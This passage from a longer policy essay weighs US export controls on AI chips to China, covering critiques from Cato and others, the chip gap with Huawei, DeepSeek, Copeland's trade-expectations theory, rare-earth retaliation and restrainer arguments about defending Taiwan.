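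Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing held up most of the shipments. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume.

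Two days later a new BIS rule on remote access took effect. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. By late 2026 Washington was willing to let approved Chinese companies buy H200s while making it harder for them to rent such chips abroad.

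### What Cato's writers object to

Clark Packard and Scott Lincicome, trade specialists at Cato, set out general principles for export controls in *Course Correction* (2023), a paper on economic policy towards China. They think it reasonable to restrict materials whose only use is in nuclear weapons, but find the decision harder for chips, which have both civilian and military uses. They want officials to tie each control closely to defence, weigh its economic cost, and almost never act without other supplier countries. They also want companies to be able to appeal quickly to a court, and controls to lapse after a set time.

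Little in the paper depends on restraint, so a supporter of primacy could agree with nearly all of it. Packard and Lincicome want the United States to outcompete China and "reassert America's global leadership". They also want it to rejoin a Pacific trade pact, partly to counter Chinese influence. Defense Priorities has published little on the chip controls themselves.

Cato's simplest objection is economic. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at Cato, told the libertarian magazine Reason in *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* (2025) that closing markets costs American companies the revenue they need for research. Without that research, he said, "we're going to start falling behind". That would also matter for security, because the controls would be eroding the lead they were meant to protect.

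The mechanism is plausible, but the loss seems to have been small for chip designers. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) estimates that China supplied perhaps 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the rules. Yet two years after the rules began, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, concluded in *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that the controls had done little harm to chipmakers' revenue and more to that of companies that make chipmaking tools. CSIS expected the losses to grow.

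The AI boom probably explains the difference. A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little if it can't sell to one country. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, even asked in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers. Mittelsteadt's argument therefore applies better to the toolmakers than to Nvidia, at least while demand elsewhere stays this strong.

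Cato's writers also expect Chinese buyers to find other suppliers. Packard and Lincicome warn that a control imposed by one country alone can move a sale to a less efficient producer while "doing nothing to enhance national security". That argument holds for products that many countries make equally well, but it fits AI chips badly. The main alternative to Nvidia in China is Huawei, and if Chinese laboratories have to buy weaker chips in smaller numbers, the control has put them at a disadvantage.

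*Course Correction* says almost nothing about evasion, though this is a serious objection on security grounds. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes smuggling and concludes that restrictions make sense but are not enough on their own. The Institute for Progress reports that manufacturers made large numbers of advanced chip dies, the bare silicon inside a chip, directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, written by an ITIF author for Tech Policy Press, mentions a report on hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies sought Nvidia chips. Those cases show that China's armed forces want the chips, but don't show whether they received them.

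Officials have usually responded to evasion with more rules, such as the remote-access rule of November 2026. Another example is the Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026. It would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places, according to a Chatham House comment, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Cato's trade scholars were most right to worry about this growth of official power. Strictly speaking, their objection is about how a government should behave, not about economics or security. A Cato Institute post on the October 2022 rules had already raised the question of whether their timing owed more to the coming midterm elections, or to the government's new subsidies for chip factories, than to security. Then in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell chips it had been blocking on security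 grounds, in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. If the chips were dangerous, the payment did not make them safer. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the deal "the model and the beta test" for other industries, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025).

Another Cato post listed legality first among the deal's serious problems. Ilya Somin, a law professor affiliated with Cato, argued in *Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* that the deal probably violates the constitution's ban on taxing exports, but doubted that anyone would soon challenge it in court. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, reached a similar view of the later 25 percent levy and thought companies and states could sue.

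The H200 licences raised the same concern. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The November 2026 rule took effect the day BIS published it, with public comment to follow. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This process was far less transparent than Packard and Lincicome wanted. Supporters of tight controls also have reason to object, because an official who can tighten a rule at will can also sell exemptions from it.

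Cato's Packard and Lincicome object, lastly, that the controls, like tariffs and subsidies, have alienated allies whose help Washington needs against China. This matters for security because the control that has held best depends on an ally. The Netherlands has kept ASML, a Dutch company, from exporting its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and none has reached China, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute.

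The diffusion rule bears out Cato's warning. It would have put limits on roughly 150 countries, including India and Brazil, and American partners and the chip industry protested before the Trump administration shelved it. In *Trump Administration Reportedly Targeting Key AI Export Regulation*, a Cato statement, Mittelsteadt called it "an immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and asked whether the planned controls on AI models would go as well. Eighteen months later a new rule removed those controls, but it also put new licence requirements on five countries, including Brazil. Such disputes have a long history. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares today's controls with those that the United States and its allies kept on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and concludes that the job is harder now.

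### Did the controls build China's chip industry?

Baums's Stimson essay is the most detailed argument that the controls help the industry they were meant to hold back. Baums criticizes the idea of a chokepoint, a stage of production that a rival needs and that one country or its friends control. The idea became influential after two Georgetown University researchers wrote about it in 2020 and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took it up in 2021. Baums objects that nobody has defined a chokepoint clearly or tested whether one can last. People in the chip industry told him there is usually more than one way to solve an engineering problem, so a technical lead doesn't stay secure for long.

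He then compares China's industry before and after the controls. A state fund set up in 2014 raised about $20 billion for Chinese chipmakers and another $32 billion in 2019, with poor results and a good deal of corruption. Chinese technology companies wouldn't buy local chips because foreign ones were better and cheaper. The American controls forced Huawei and others to buy from local suppliers, and Huawei sent its engineers to help them improve. On this account, Washington gave struggling Chinese suppliers the customers that Beijing's subsidies had not. A partner at a Chinese investment fund called the controls "great news".

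The essay is weaker on costs. It cites an estimate that American companies would lose $83 billion in annual sales and 124,000 jobs if they lost the entire Chinese market, but controls on advanced chips close only part of that market. A narrower estimate, which Baums takes from the research firm Rhodium Group, is more relevant. It puts the cost to American makers of chip equipment at $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion a year.

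Baums also concedes that China would keep replacing Western technology even if Washington lifted the controls. Events have proved him right, which weakens the case for lifting them now, because doing so can't win back sales that the Chinese government forbids. After the administration cleared the H20 in August 2025, Beijing told Chinese firms in September not to buy Nvidia products. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) takes this as proof that the American ban had been doing what China wanted. Reason (2025) noted a press report, within days of the H200 decision, that Beijing would limit purchases of that chip too. By November 2026, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had confirmed the report.

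Those who favour selling also argue that it would keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. Each programmer who switches to Huawei's system makes that system more useful to others. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* rejects this argument. It may have been a good one in 2022, but Beijing now seems determined to build its own system and willing to leave its AI companies short of chips in the meantime.

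The CSIS assessment is the fairest summary of the effect on Chinese policy. China was already trying to make its own chips before October 2022, and the controls did not cause that policy but "no doubt accelerated" it. Dohmen and colleagues reach a more cautious version of Baums's conclusion: the controls may spur China's industry, reduce American leverage and raise tensions. (Whether they make war more likely is a separate matter.)

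Hardly any of these critics are restrainers. Baums, a German Marshall Fund fellow who wrote for Stimson as an outside author, complains that America is trading "long-term dominance" for a short-term advantage, but a restrainer wouldn't see losing dominance as a harm. Dohmen and Feldgoise worked on Chinese technology at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and their article doesn't make them restrainers. Kupchan, a professor at Georgetown, comes closest. He has argued for pulling back from the Middle East while keeping the main alliances in Europe and Asia, which might pass the loose test that Priebe and colleagues use but wouldn't make him a restrainer on China. ITIF wants America to keep its lead in chips.

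Quincy's Jake Werner is the clear exception. Baums quotes him as writing that every attempt to exclude China, however tailored, "inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes". The rules have had gaps, but a control with gaps can still reduce supply.

### How far behind are China's chips?

Defenders of the controls say critics expect too much of them. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls them a "speed bump", one tool among many for keeping a lead. By that standard, the controls work if China has fewer good chips than it would have had without them.

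Individual American chips are better than Chinese ones, though by less than some defenders of the controls suggest. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the Huawei 910C, China's best chip at the time, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing gave a much larger figure, saying the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts the H200 at about six times the H20, the best American chip that Chinese firms could legally buy until then. That ratio doesn't describe the gap with Huawei. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from BISI, a small British institute, applies the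 sixfold figure to Huawei's chips but also puts them at 60 to 70 percent of the H200's capability. Both figures can't be right, and 60 to 70 percent is closer to the AI Frontiers comparison.

Quantity is the bigger problem for China. The Institute for Progress estimates that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year (Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H200). *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses this range to estimate that the 900,000 chips allowed under the January 2026 rule equal about two years of Chinese production. The full range runs from eighteen months to four years. BISI says that Huawei can make its best chips only in the hundreds of thousands, while Nvidia produces millions. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants tighter controls, also stresses that H200s are far beyond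 what China can make at scale.

These estimates may soon be out of date. AEI reports that Huawei is close to making millions of advanced AI chips with an older generation of ASML machines that China was able to buy. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Chinese chips were expected to supply 30 to 40 percent of the country's AI compute in 2026, up from less than 10 percent in 2024. This growth supports Baums's view. But if the forecast is right, China still got most of its AI compute from foreign chips four years after the controls began.

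The same post cites the Institute for Progress's estimate of how chip sales would affect the US lead in AI compute. With no chip exports, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the ratio could fall as low as 1.2. Neither government has allowed unrestricted sales, since Washington capped them and Beijing stopped most of the imports. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, which is useful to them but far below the cap. The estimate also counts only new chips, although countries can keep using old ones.

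### What DeepSeek's success can and can't prove

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did well against the best American ones, and critics of the controls were quick to cite it. Reason argued that prohibiting sales of powerful chips had not stopped DeepSeek. But the Institute for Progress points out that DeepSeek trained its models on American chips that were legal when it got them, because the restrictions came too late. These were H800s, slowed versions of the H100 that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the threshold in the 2022 rules was badly chosen, but we can learn much less from it about the rules that replaced them.

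DeepSeek's own account supports the defenders of chip controls. According to CNAS, its founder has said the controls were the company's biggest constraint, and CNAS reported in 2026 that other Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to excuse disappointing results or attract state support. But exaggeration less easily explains why Chinese internet companies bought H200s when they could, while their government wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

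Even a Chinese model trained entirely under the later rules would not settle whether the controls work. Their effect is the difference between that model and the one China would have built without them, and nobody can observe the model that was never built.

Suppose a model's ability equals its developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Under the controls, a Chinese laboratory has 10 units of compute and very good engineers, whose methods have an efficiency of 5, so its model reaches 50. Its American rival's model reaches 60. Without the controls, the Chinese laboratory would have bought 40 units of compute and, with the same methods, reached 200, far ahead of its rival. The controls have therefore held the laboratory back, even though newspapers report that they have failed because China has almost caught up.

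Critics can fairly reply that the engineers became so efficient because of the shortage. Suppose that with plenty of chips they would have got only 2 units of work from each. The total without controls would then be 80, and the controls would have reduced it by 30. If they would have got only 1.25 units from each, the total would be 50 with or without controls. So the controls fail to slow the laboratory only if scarcity improves its methods by at least as much as it cuts its compute, which in this example means fourfold. The Chinese model built under the controls is the same in all three cases.

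It seems unlikely that engineers would make an improvement that large only under pressure. Laboratories with plenty of chips also want to use them well, because a more efficient method lets them build a better model for the same money. That is the main reason to think that the controls have slowed Chinese AI, though the size of the effect is unknown. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the Chinese models that the Heritage Foundation said nearly match the best American ones in 2026, show that the controls have not kept China far behind. That is a failure if Sullivan's aim was the largest possible lead, but by the same reasoning, China might have done even better with more chips.

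A December 2026 statement by Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, partly supports both sides. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer do more with the same chips, has dominated the recent growth in what AI models can do. This helps the critics' case, because chip controls don't block ideas, and Chinese researchers can read published work or make their own discoveries. But Kaplan also wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which methods work, and experiments need chips. In the example above, the laboratory with 40 units could test many more ideas than the one with 10, so its efficiency might well have risen faster.

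Kaplan's remark about algorithms is also about change over time. If a new method doubles what every laboratory gets from its chips, American and Chinese models both improve and the ratio between them stays the same. The finding would count heavily against the controls only if Chinese laboratories could invent or copy new methods about as fast as American ones with far fewer chips. Judging by their recent models, they can do this to some extent. Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter controls. The remark about algorithms is more credible because it is awkward for that position, while the remark on compute supports it and so calls for a little more caution.

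How much a delay is worth depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics contrasts arrival in two or three years with arrival in a decade or more. If AI transforms military and economic power soon, a shortage of chips now may matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If it takes much longer, China has time to build that industry, and the United States will have given up customers and influence for a head start that no longer exists. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, from February 2026, defended the H200 sales on the assumption that superintelligence was not close, citing signs that AI progress had levelled off. Progress has been rapid since then, so anyone who wants to loosen the controls now needs a different argument.

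## Do chips make war between the United States and China more likely?

A chip shortage may slow Chinese AI, but that wouldn't be worth making war more likely. One argument in the restraint debate is that cutting China off from chips makes it more hostile. Another is that Taiwan's chip factories aren't worth an American war. These arguments are in some tension, because the case for staying out of a war over Taiwan relies partly on China's need for Western technology, and export controls push China to do without it.

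### Copeland's theory and the oil embargo of 1941

Dale Copeland, a realist at the University of Virginia, has spent much of his career studying how trade restrictions can lead to war. Liberal theorists generally expect trade to keep the peace, since both sides would lose customers in a war. Many realists reply that a state that depends on others for vital goods may fight to secure them. Copeland's trade expectations theory allows for both outcomes, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they have good reason to behave moderately. If they expect other states to cut them off, they foresee their country becoming poorer and then weaker, so fighting now looks better than fighting later.

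*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022), a Foreign Affairs essay, applies this argument to Japan. From about 1880 to 1930, Japan grew by trading and let itself depend on foreign raw materials. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the United States formed more closed economic blocs, and Japan expanded to secure its supplies. This made Japan look more aggressive and gave those countries new reasons to restrict its imports. When President Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil in 1941, its leaders went to war rather than accept decline.

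Copeland compares Taiwan's chips with that oil. In 2022 China got more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips from Taiwan. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off this supply, he wrote, they might decide to take the island at once. He also thought China's dependence on the chips was restraining it. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that August, China fired missiles and restricted Taiwanese farm goods but left the chip trade alone.

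Copeland's essay appeared about six weeks before the chip controls of October 2022. In it, he advised Washington to assure Beijing that China would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it couldn't have the Dutch machines used to make them. He would therefore have kept the control on ASML's most advanced machines, which has held best, without restricting the chips themselves. Washington restricted both, though China could still buy ordinary chips for phones and laptops. Copeland doesn't call for a smaller American military in the essay, so it is safer to call him a realist whose theory helps restrainers than a restrainer himself.

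Copeland's 2024 book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, develops the theory further. According to Nathaniel Smith's review for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, Copeland models two great powers, each of which trades in three realms: with its own allies, with neutral states and with its rival's partners. The trade a power expects in the second and third realms matters most. Each power also judges whether the other is rational and whether it wants security or glory. If a rival seems to be turning from security to glory, the other power expects less trade and hardens its policy, and the rival responds in kind.

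Copeland tests this against American foreign policy from the Revolutionary War to the end of the Cold War. He thinks expectations matter even when there is hardly any trade. He asks, for instance, whether Khrushchev would have worried so much about Soviet inferiority before the Cuban Missile Crisis if he had not thought the Americans wanted to ruin his country's economy.

In his book, Copeland describes several possible futures for China without predicting which will happen. China's economy may overtake America's or level off, and its leaders may stay concerned with security or start to pursue national glory. He doubts that China has already peaked. He mainly advises against worsening a rival's economic decline, because declining trade prospects can provoke violence. He also says that China's overseas investment isn't necessarily aggressive, since every great power tries to widen its trade,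 and that apparent glory-seeking may be an attempt to manage weakness at home. On this theory, chip controls would be most dangerous if China's growth stalled and its leaders blamed Washington.

In an earlier book, Copeland examined forty cases between 1790 and 1991 and found support for the same theory in about 87 percent of them. Benjamin Fordham, the book's harshest reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), objected that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. That leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how often a state that expects to lose trade goes to war. The Soviet Union, for example, faced Western technology controls for four decades without attacking the countries that imposed them, though Copeland would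 say that poor trade prospects made the Cold War worse.

Fordham also thought Copeland neglected Japanese politics. Political violence, including assassinations, had helped put uncompromising men in charge in Tokyo, and they went to war even though many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have responded differently to the same embargo. If Fordham is right, the effect of chip controls depends a good deal on who governs China and how they reached power.

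Historians disagree about American intentions too. Lehmann (2009) argues that Washington had encouraged Japan's dependence on American oil for years and imposed the embargo deliberately. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, instead describes officials fighting over how to apply sanctions and each government misreading the other. Barnhart's account is more worrying for chip policy, because American rules on chip sales to China have changed direction several times since 2025 and Beijing has to guess what they mean.

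Still, chips differ from oil in ways that make 1941 a poor guide. A navy without oil stops within months, while a data centre without new chips keeps running on its old ones. China can also learn to make chips, whereas Japan had no way to make oil. Japan could capture oil fields and pump them, but capturing and running a chip factory is much harder. More than four years after the controls began, China has not attacked Taiwan and has even held up shipments of American chips it could have had, as a government would if it had decided to become self-sufficient. Copeland's theory allows for this response, which is much less dangerous than an invasion.

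### Werner on exclusion

In *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* (2023), Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute objects to the Biden administration's habit of calling every measure against China "competition". In his account, competitors share a market and a set of rules, and the loser can try again, whereas exclusion removes one side from the market. Coca-Cola and Pepsi compete, in his example, while Mexican drug cartels try to eliminate each other. He thinks competitors accept limits only when they both gain from the wider system. The United States and China once had that shared interest in opposing the Soviet Union, and later in market-led globalisation.

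Chips are Werner's main example of exclusion because both countries consider them vital to future wealth and power. He traces the policy to the Obama administration, which looked for legal grounds to act against Huawei. Trump's restrictions on chips and software then cut Huawei's smartphone sales by 80 percent between 2020 and 2021, and Biden enlisted allies to close gaps in the controls. Werner argues that Chinese leaders took this to mean the United States had no room for their country's success, which helped the people in Beijing who wanted confrontation. He mostly uses the word "containment" for military groupings in Asia, but he describes the chip controls in much the same way.

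Werner is persuasive on how restrictions look from Beijing, but he also writes that exclusion from an important field "necessarily leads to conflict". He sometimes uses "conflict" to mean retaliation and sometimes to mean war, and evidence that exclusion leads to retaliation doesn't prove that it leads to war.

Other writing Quincy has published on the controls deals less with war. Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, republished the 2024 article *Has Biden's China chip war backfired?* from the Nonzero Newsletter. The article calls the controls a "Cold War II campaign" but is mainly about whether they have worked.

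### What happened when China retaliated

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, which go into products such as car motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, it put export controls on seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The two governments agreed on a truce in May, but China was slow to issue export licences, and some American manufacturers began to shut down operations for lack of supplies.

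The dispute soon extended to chips. The day after the truce, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, according to a Chinese trade expert's account, Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. In late June, China said it would approve eligible exports if Washington lifted certain restrictions. American suppliers of chip-design software then regained their Chinese customers, according to Caixin Global's *China, U.S. Race to Deny the Other Economic Leverage* (2025). Caixin Global's *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were also part of the rare-earth talks.

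China went further in October with new rules that claimed authority over the entire AI chip supply chain, including companies outside China, according to Schneider and Ottinger's *Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The United States had done much the same in 2022, when it applied its own rules to foreign firms. China's restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls, according to The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025). After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the White House announced that China would suspend the added controls and end investigations of American chip companies (Fortune, 2025). The two governments have since extended the truce through January 2027, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

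Older Chinese restrictions on other minerals did more lasting damage. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's Mineral Export Restrictions* (2025) found that China exported almost no raw gallium, which goes into some chips and radars, in 2025, and that the European price of gallium rose by 365 percent.

These events support Werner's prediction that China would retaliate, though the April controls were a response to tariffs, not chip rules. They don't support the prediction of war. China had an effective economic weapon, used it, and got concessions. Japan had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States in 1941. A government that can shut down its rival's factories has less need to use military force, so China's hold on rare earths may make the chip dispute less likely to lead to war, though more expensive.

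### Would China be able to fight without the chips?

Supporters of the controls answer that a hostile China with weaker weapons is less dangerous than a friendlier one with better weapons, because a government that doubts it can win is less likely to start a war. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) and Steinfeld (2025) both describe holding back China's military as one of the officials' aims. Copeland concedes part of the supporters' argument when he warns that open trade can help a dependent state catch up and become a threat.

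The controls probably do little to prevent an invasion of Taiwan in the next few years, because the landing ships, missiles and mines used in such a war mostly don't need the newest AI chips. They could weaken China more in the 2030s if AI comes to direct large numbers of autonomous weapons or speeds up military research.

The delay also creates a danger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) recommends wider controls because America has "a limited window of opportunity" and should use it to rebuild its industries. Chinese planners can read this argument too, and if they believed the controls would leave their forces steadily further behind, they would have a reason to act early. At present they seem to expect China to catch up, and that expectation probably does more to prevent war than the shortage of chips does.

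### McCallion's case against fighting for chips

On Taiwan, restrainers address a different fear, that America would have to go to war to save its own chip supply. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues against going to war for that reason. Defense Priorities, the think tank where Christopher McCallion is a fellow, published the paper two days before the October 2022 controls. At the time, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, and American factories made none.

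Some officials feared that China would seize those factories and leap ahead. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said that America was 110 miles from falling two generations behind, referring to the width of the Taiwan Strait. McCallion replies that the factories would be useless to China. Fighting might wreck them, a sudden shutdown would damage the equipment, and many of the engineers would probably leave or refuse to cooperate. Even undamaged factories would soon stop, because they need ASML's machines and equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. According to an industry study he cites, the supply chain has at least fifty points where a single region dominates. Most of these points are in the United States or allied countries, which could cut China off.

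This part of the paper has held up well. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, has said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). This evidence shows that China would not gain the chips, but America would still lose them. Erickson, Collins and Pottinger (2024) likewise argue that Taiwan's fate matters whether Beijing restarts the factories or Western sanctions keep them idle.

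Many Taiwanese leaders believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for their chips deters China from attacking and commits America to help. McCallion thinks the shield deters China only weakly. He argues that if Beijing cares about losing the chips, it can wait until it makes its own, and if it cares enough about Taiwan to fight the United States, a chip shortage won't stop it. He adds that faith in the shield has probably encouraged Taiwan to spend too little on defence.

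McCallion's argument overlooks the combined effect of a war and a chip shortage. A government willing to accept either one might still hesitate to accept both. A deterrent that makes Beijing wait ten years is also useful, and McCallion himself wants to delay a war for as long as possible.

McCallion then compares the cost of losing the chips with the cost of fighting. An industry study estimated that a year without Taiwan's factories would cost makers of electronic devices $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. RAND estimated that a year of severe war would shrink America's economy by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent. The American economy produces well over $20 trillion a year, so even a 5 percent loss would cost the United States more than $1 trillion, not counting the dead or the risk of nuclear war. McCallion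 asks how anyone can call the loss of the chips unbearable and then propose a remedy that may cost far more.

McCallion expects an American military buildup to make war more likely, although the usual view is that a strong enough threat would prevent it. New American forces would take years to arrive, and the faster they came, the more pressure Beijing would feel to attack before its chances got worse. He thinks the buildup would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. This danger is real, but it depends on Beijing having already decided that it must eventually take Taiwan by force. McCallion also says that Beijing sees invasion as a last resort. A government with that view could respond to a stronger defence by continuing to wait.

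McCallion therefore wants Washington to buy time while the United States, South Korea, Japan and Germany build more chip factories. Washington would reaffirm its One China policy, under which it recognises Beijing as China's government and acknowledges, without accepting, its claim to Taiwan. It would also stop sending senior officials to the island and avoid a large military buildup nearby. He concludes that the problem calls for economic policy, and says almost nothing about whether to defend Taiwan.

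### From ambiguity to staying out

Restrainers have since gone further than McCallion. In *The Taiwan Fixation*, Kavanagh and Wertheim (2025) propose that the United States arm and resupply Taiwan but plan to keep its own troops out. Kavanagh works at Defense Priorities and Wertheim at the Carnegie Endowment. They would use American aid to push Taiwan to raise its defence spending from about 2.5 percent of its output to at least 4 percent by 2030, mostly for missiles, mines and drones. On chips, they repeat McCallion's point about foreign inputs and admit that cutting off those inputs would disrupt America's own supply. They cite a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States will make 28 percent of the world's advanced chips by 2032.

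In 2025, Kavanagh and Wertheim still wanted Washington to keep its policy of strategic ambiguity, which leaves open whether America would fight for Taiwan. In *Why Taiwan's survival depends on realistic defense* (2025), a reply to a critic, they agreed that announcing America would not defend Taiwan "would be a mistake", because the uncertainty helps to deter Beijing.

Less than a year later, Kavanagh changed her mind. Her March 2026 Brookings paper, *A strategy for staying out*, recommends an explicit policy of not intervening. She would move American forces away from Taiwan first and announce the policy only when the move was largely complete. She argues that American troops near the island could drag the United States into a war, and that China's military buildup has made such a war far more destructive. She estimates that each side could lose tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

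She also disagrees with McCallion, who writes for the same think tank, about the silicon shield. She thinks Beijing's reliance on TSMC probably does deter it for now. If TSMC's factories were gone, she expects the United States would recover faster than China, because it owns the design software and much of the intellectual property, while China still lacks key technologies. She wants Washington to build factories at home while China still needs TSMC, and to stockpile older chips as a fallback.

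Brookings (2026) published Kavanagh's paper with four others, all of which argue for making Chinese leaders doubt that an invasion could succeed. Templeman (2026), for example, believes there is still room to keep the peace and wants a more credible American commitment. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* is closer to Kavanagh's view. It calls the present policy dangerous and argues that China would be unlikely to invade if America stepped back, because an invasion would still be very risky.

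Nobody can test that prediction safely. Kavanagh admits it is "hard to say whether retrenchment will increase the risk of war", and her 2026 recommendation gives up a deterrent she defended in 2025. Her argument works only if staying out is better for America even when China does attack, so it depends heavily on how much losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States.

### What AI adds to the cost

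AI has raised the cost of losing Taiwan's chips since McCallion wrote. In his figures, the most advanced logic chips made up only 2 percent of the chip market. TSMC still makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips and 99 percent of those used to train leading AI models, according to the 2026 article *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*. Losing TSMC's chips would stop most of the growth in the world's AI compute. Kavanagh treats advanced chips as a question of economic resilience and doesn't discuss what they mean for AI.

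New American factories reduce dependence on Taiwan less than the forecasts suggest. TSMC now makes cutting-edge chips in Arizona, as McCallion expected, but the Center for European Policy Analysis notes that materials, suppliers and advanced packaging remain in Taiwan. Packaging joins an AI processor to its memory, and Nvidia's best chips can't work without it. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* reports that all of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging Nvidia uses is in Taiwan, so a chip made in Arizona may still need a Taiwanese factory to finish it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?* predicts that America will rely on Taiwan for decades.

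AI also weakens Kavanagh's claim that the United States would recover first. American companies get nearly all their new AI chips from TSMC, while China gets a growing share of its AI compute from its own suppliers. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new chips, and China would keep much of its smaller supply. The American lead would then shrink every year until new factories opened elsewhere. It would not vanish quickly, because existing chips would keep working and the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, against China's 15 percent, by the figures that Pham and Scholten cite.

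This makes it more important to prevent an attack on Taiwan, but not necessarily more important to fight if one happens. Kavanagh expects a war to destroy the factories, so the United States could win and still lose the chips. A promise to fight is justified only if it lowers the chance of an attack enough to outweigh the larger disaster that would follow if the promise failed.

Suppose that America would lose 1 unit if it lost Taiwan's chip output, and 4 more in a war with China. If China attacks, America loses 5 by fighting and 1 by staying out, so a promise to fight is worth making only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than 80 percent. If AI makes the output worth 3 units, America loses 7 by fighting and 3 by staying out, and the promise is worth making if it cuts the chance by more than about 57 percent. These numbers are invented and leave out Taiwan's freedom and America's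 other allies. In both cases America loses more by fighting than by staying out, so AI can strengthen the case for a commitment without making the chips worth a war. But if McCallion is right that a military buildup makes an attack more likely, the promise is not worth making, however much the chips are worth.

### The trouble with relying on chokepoints

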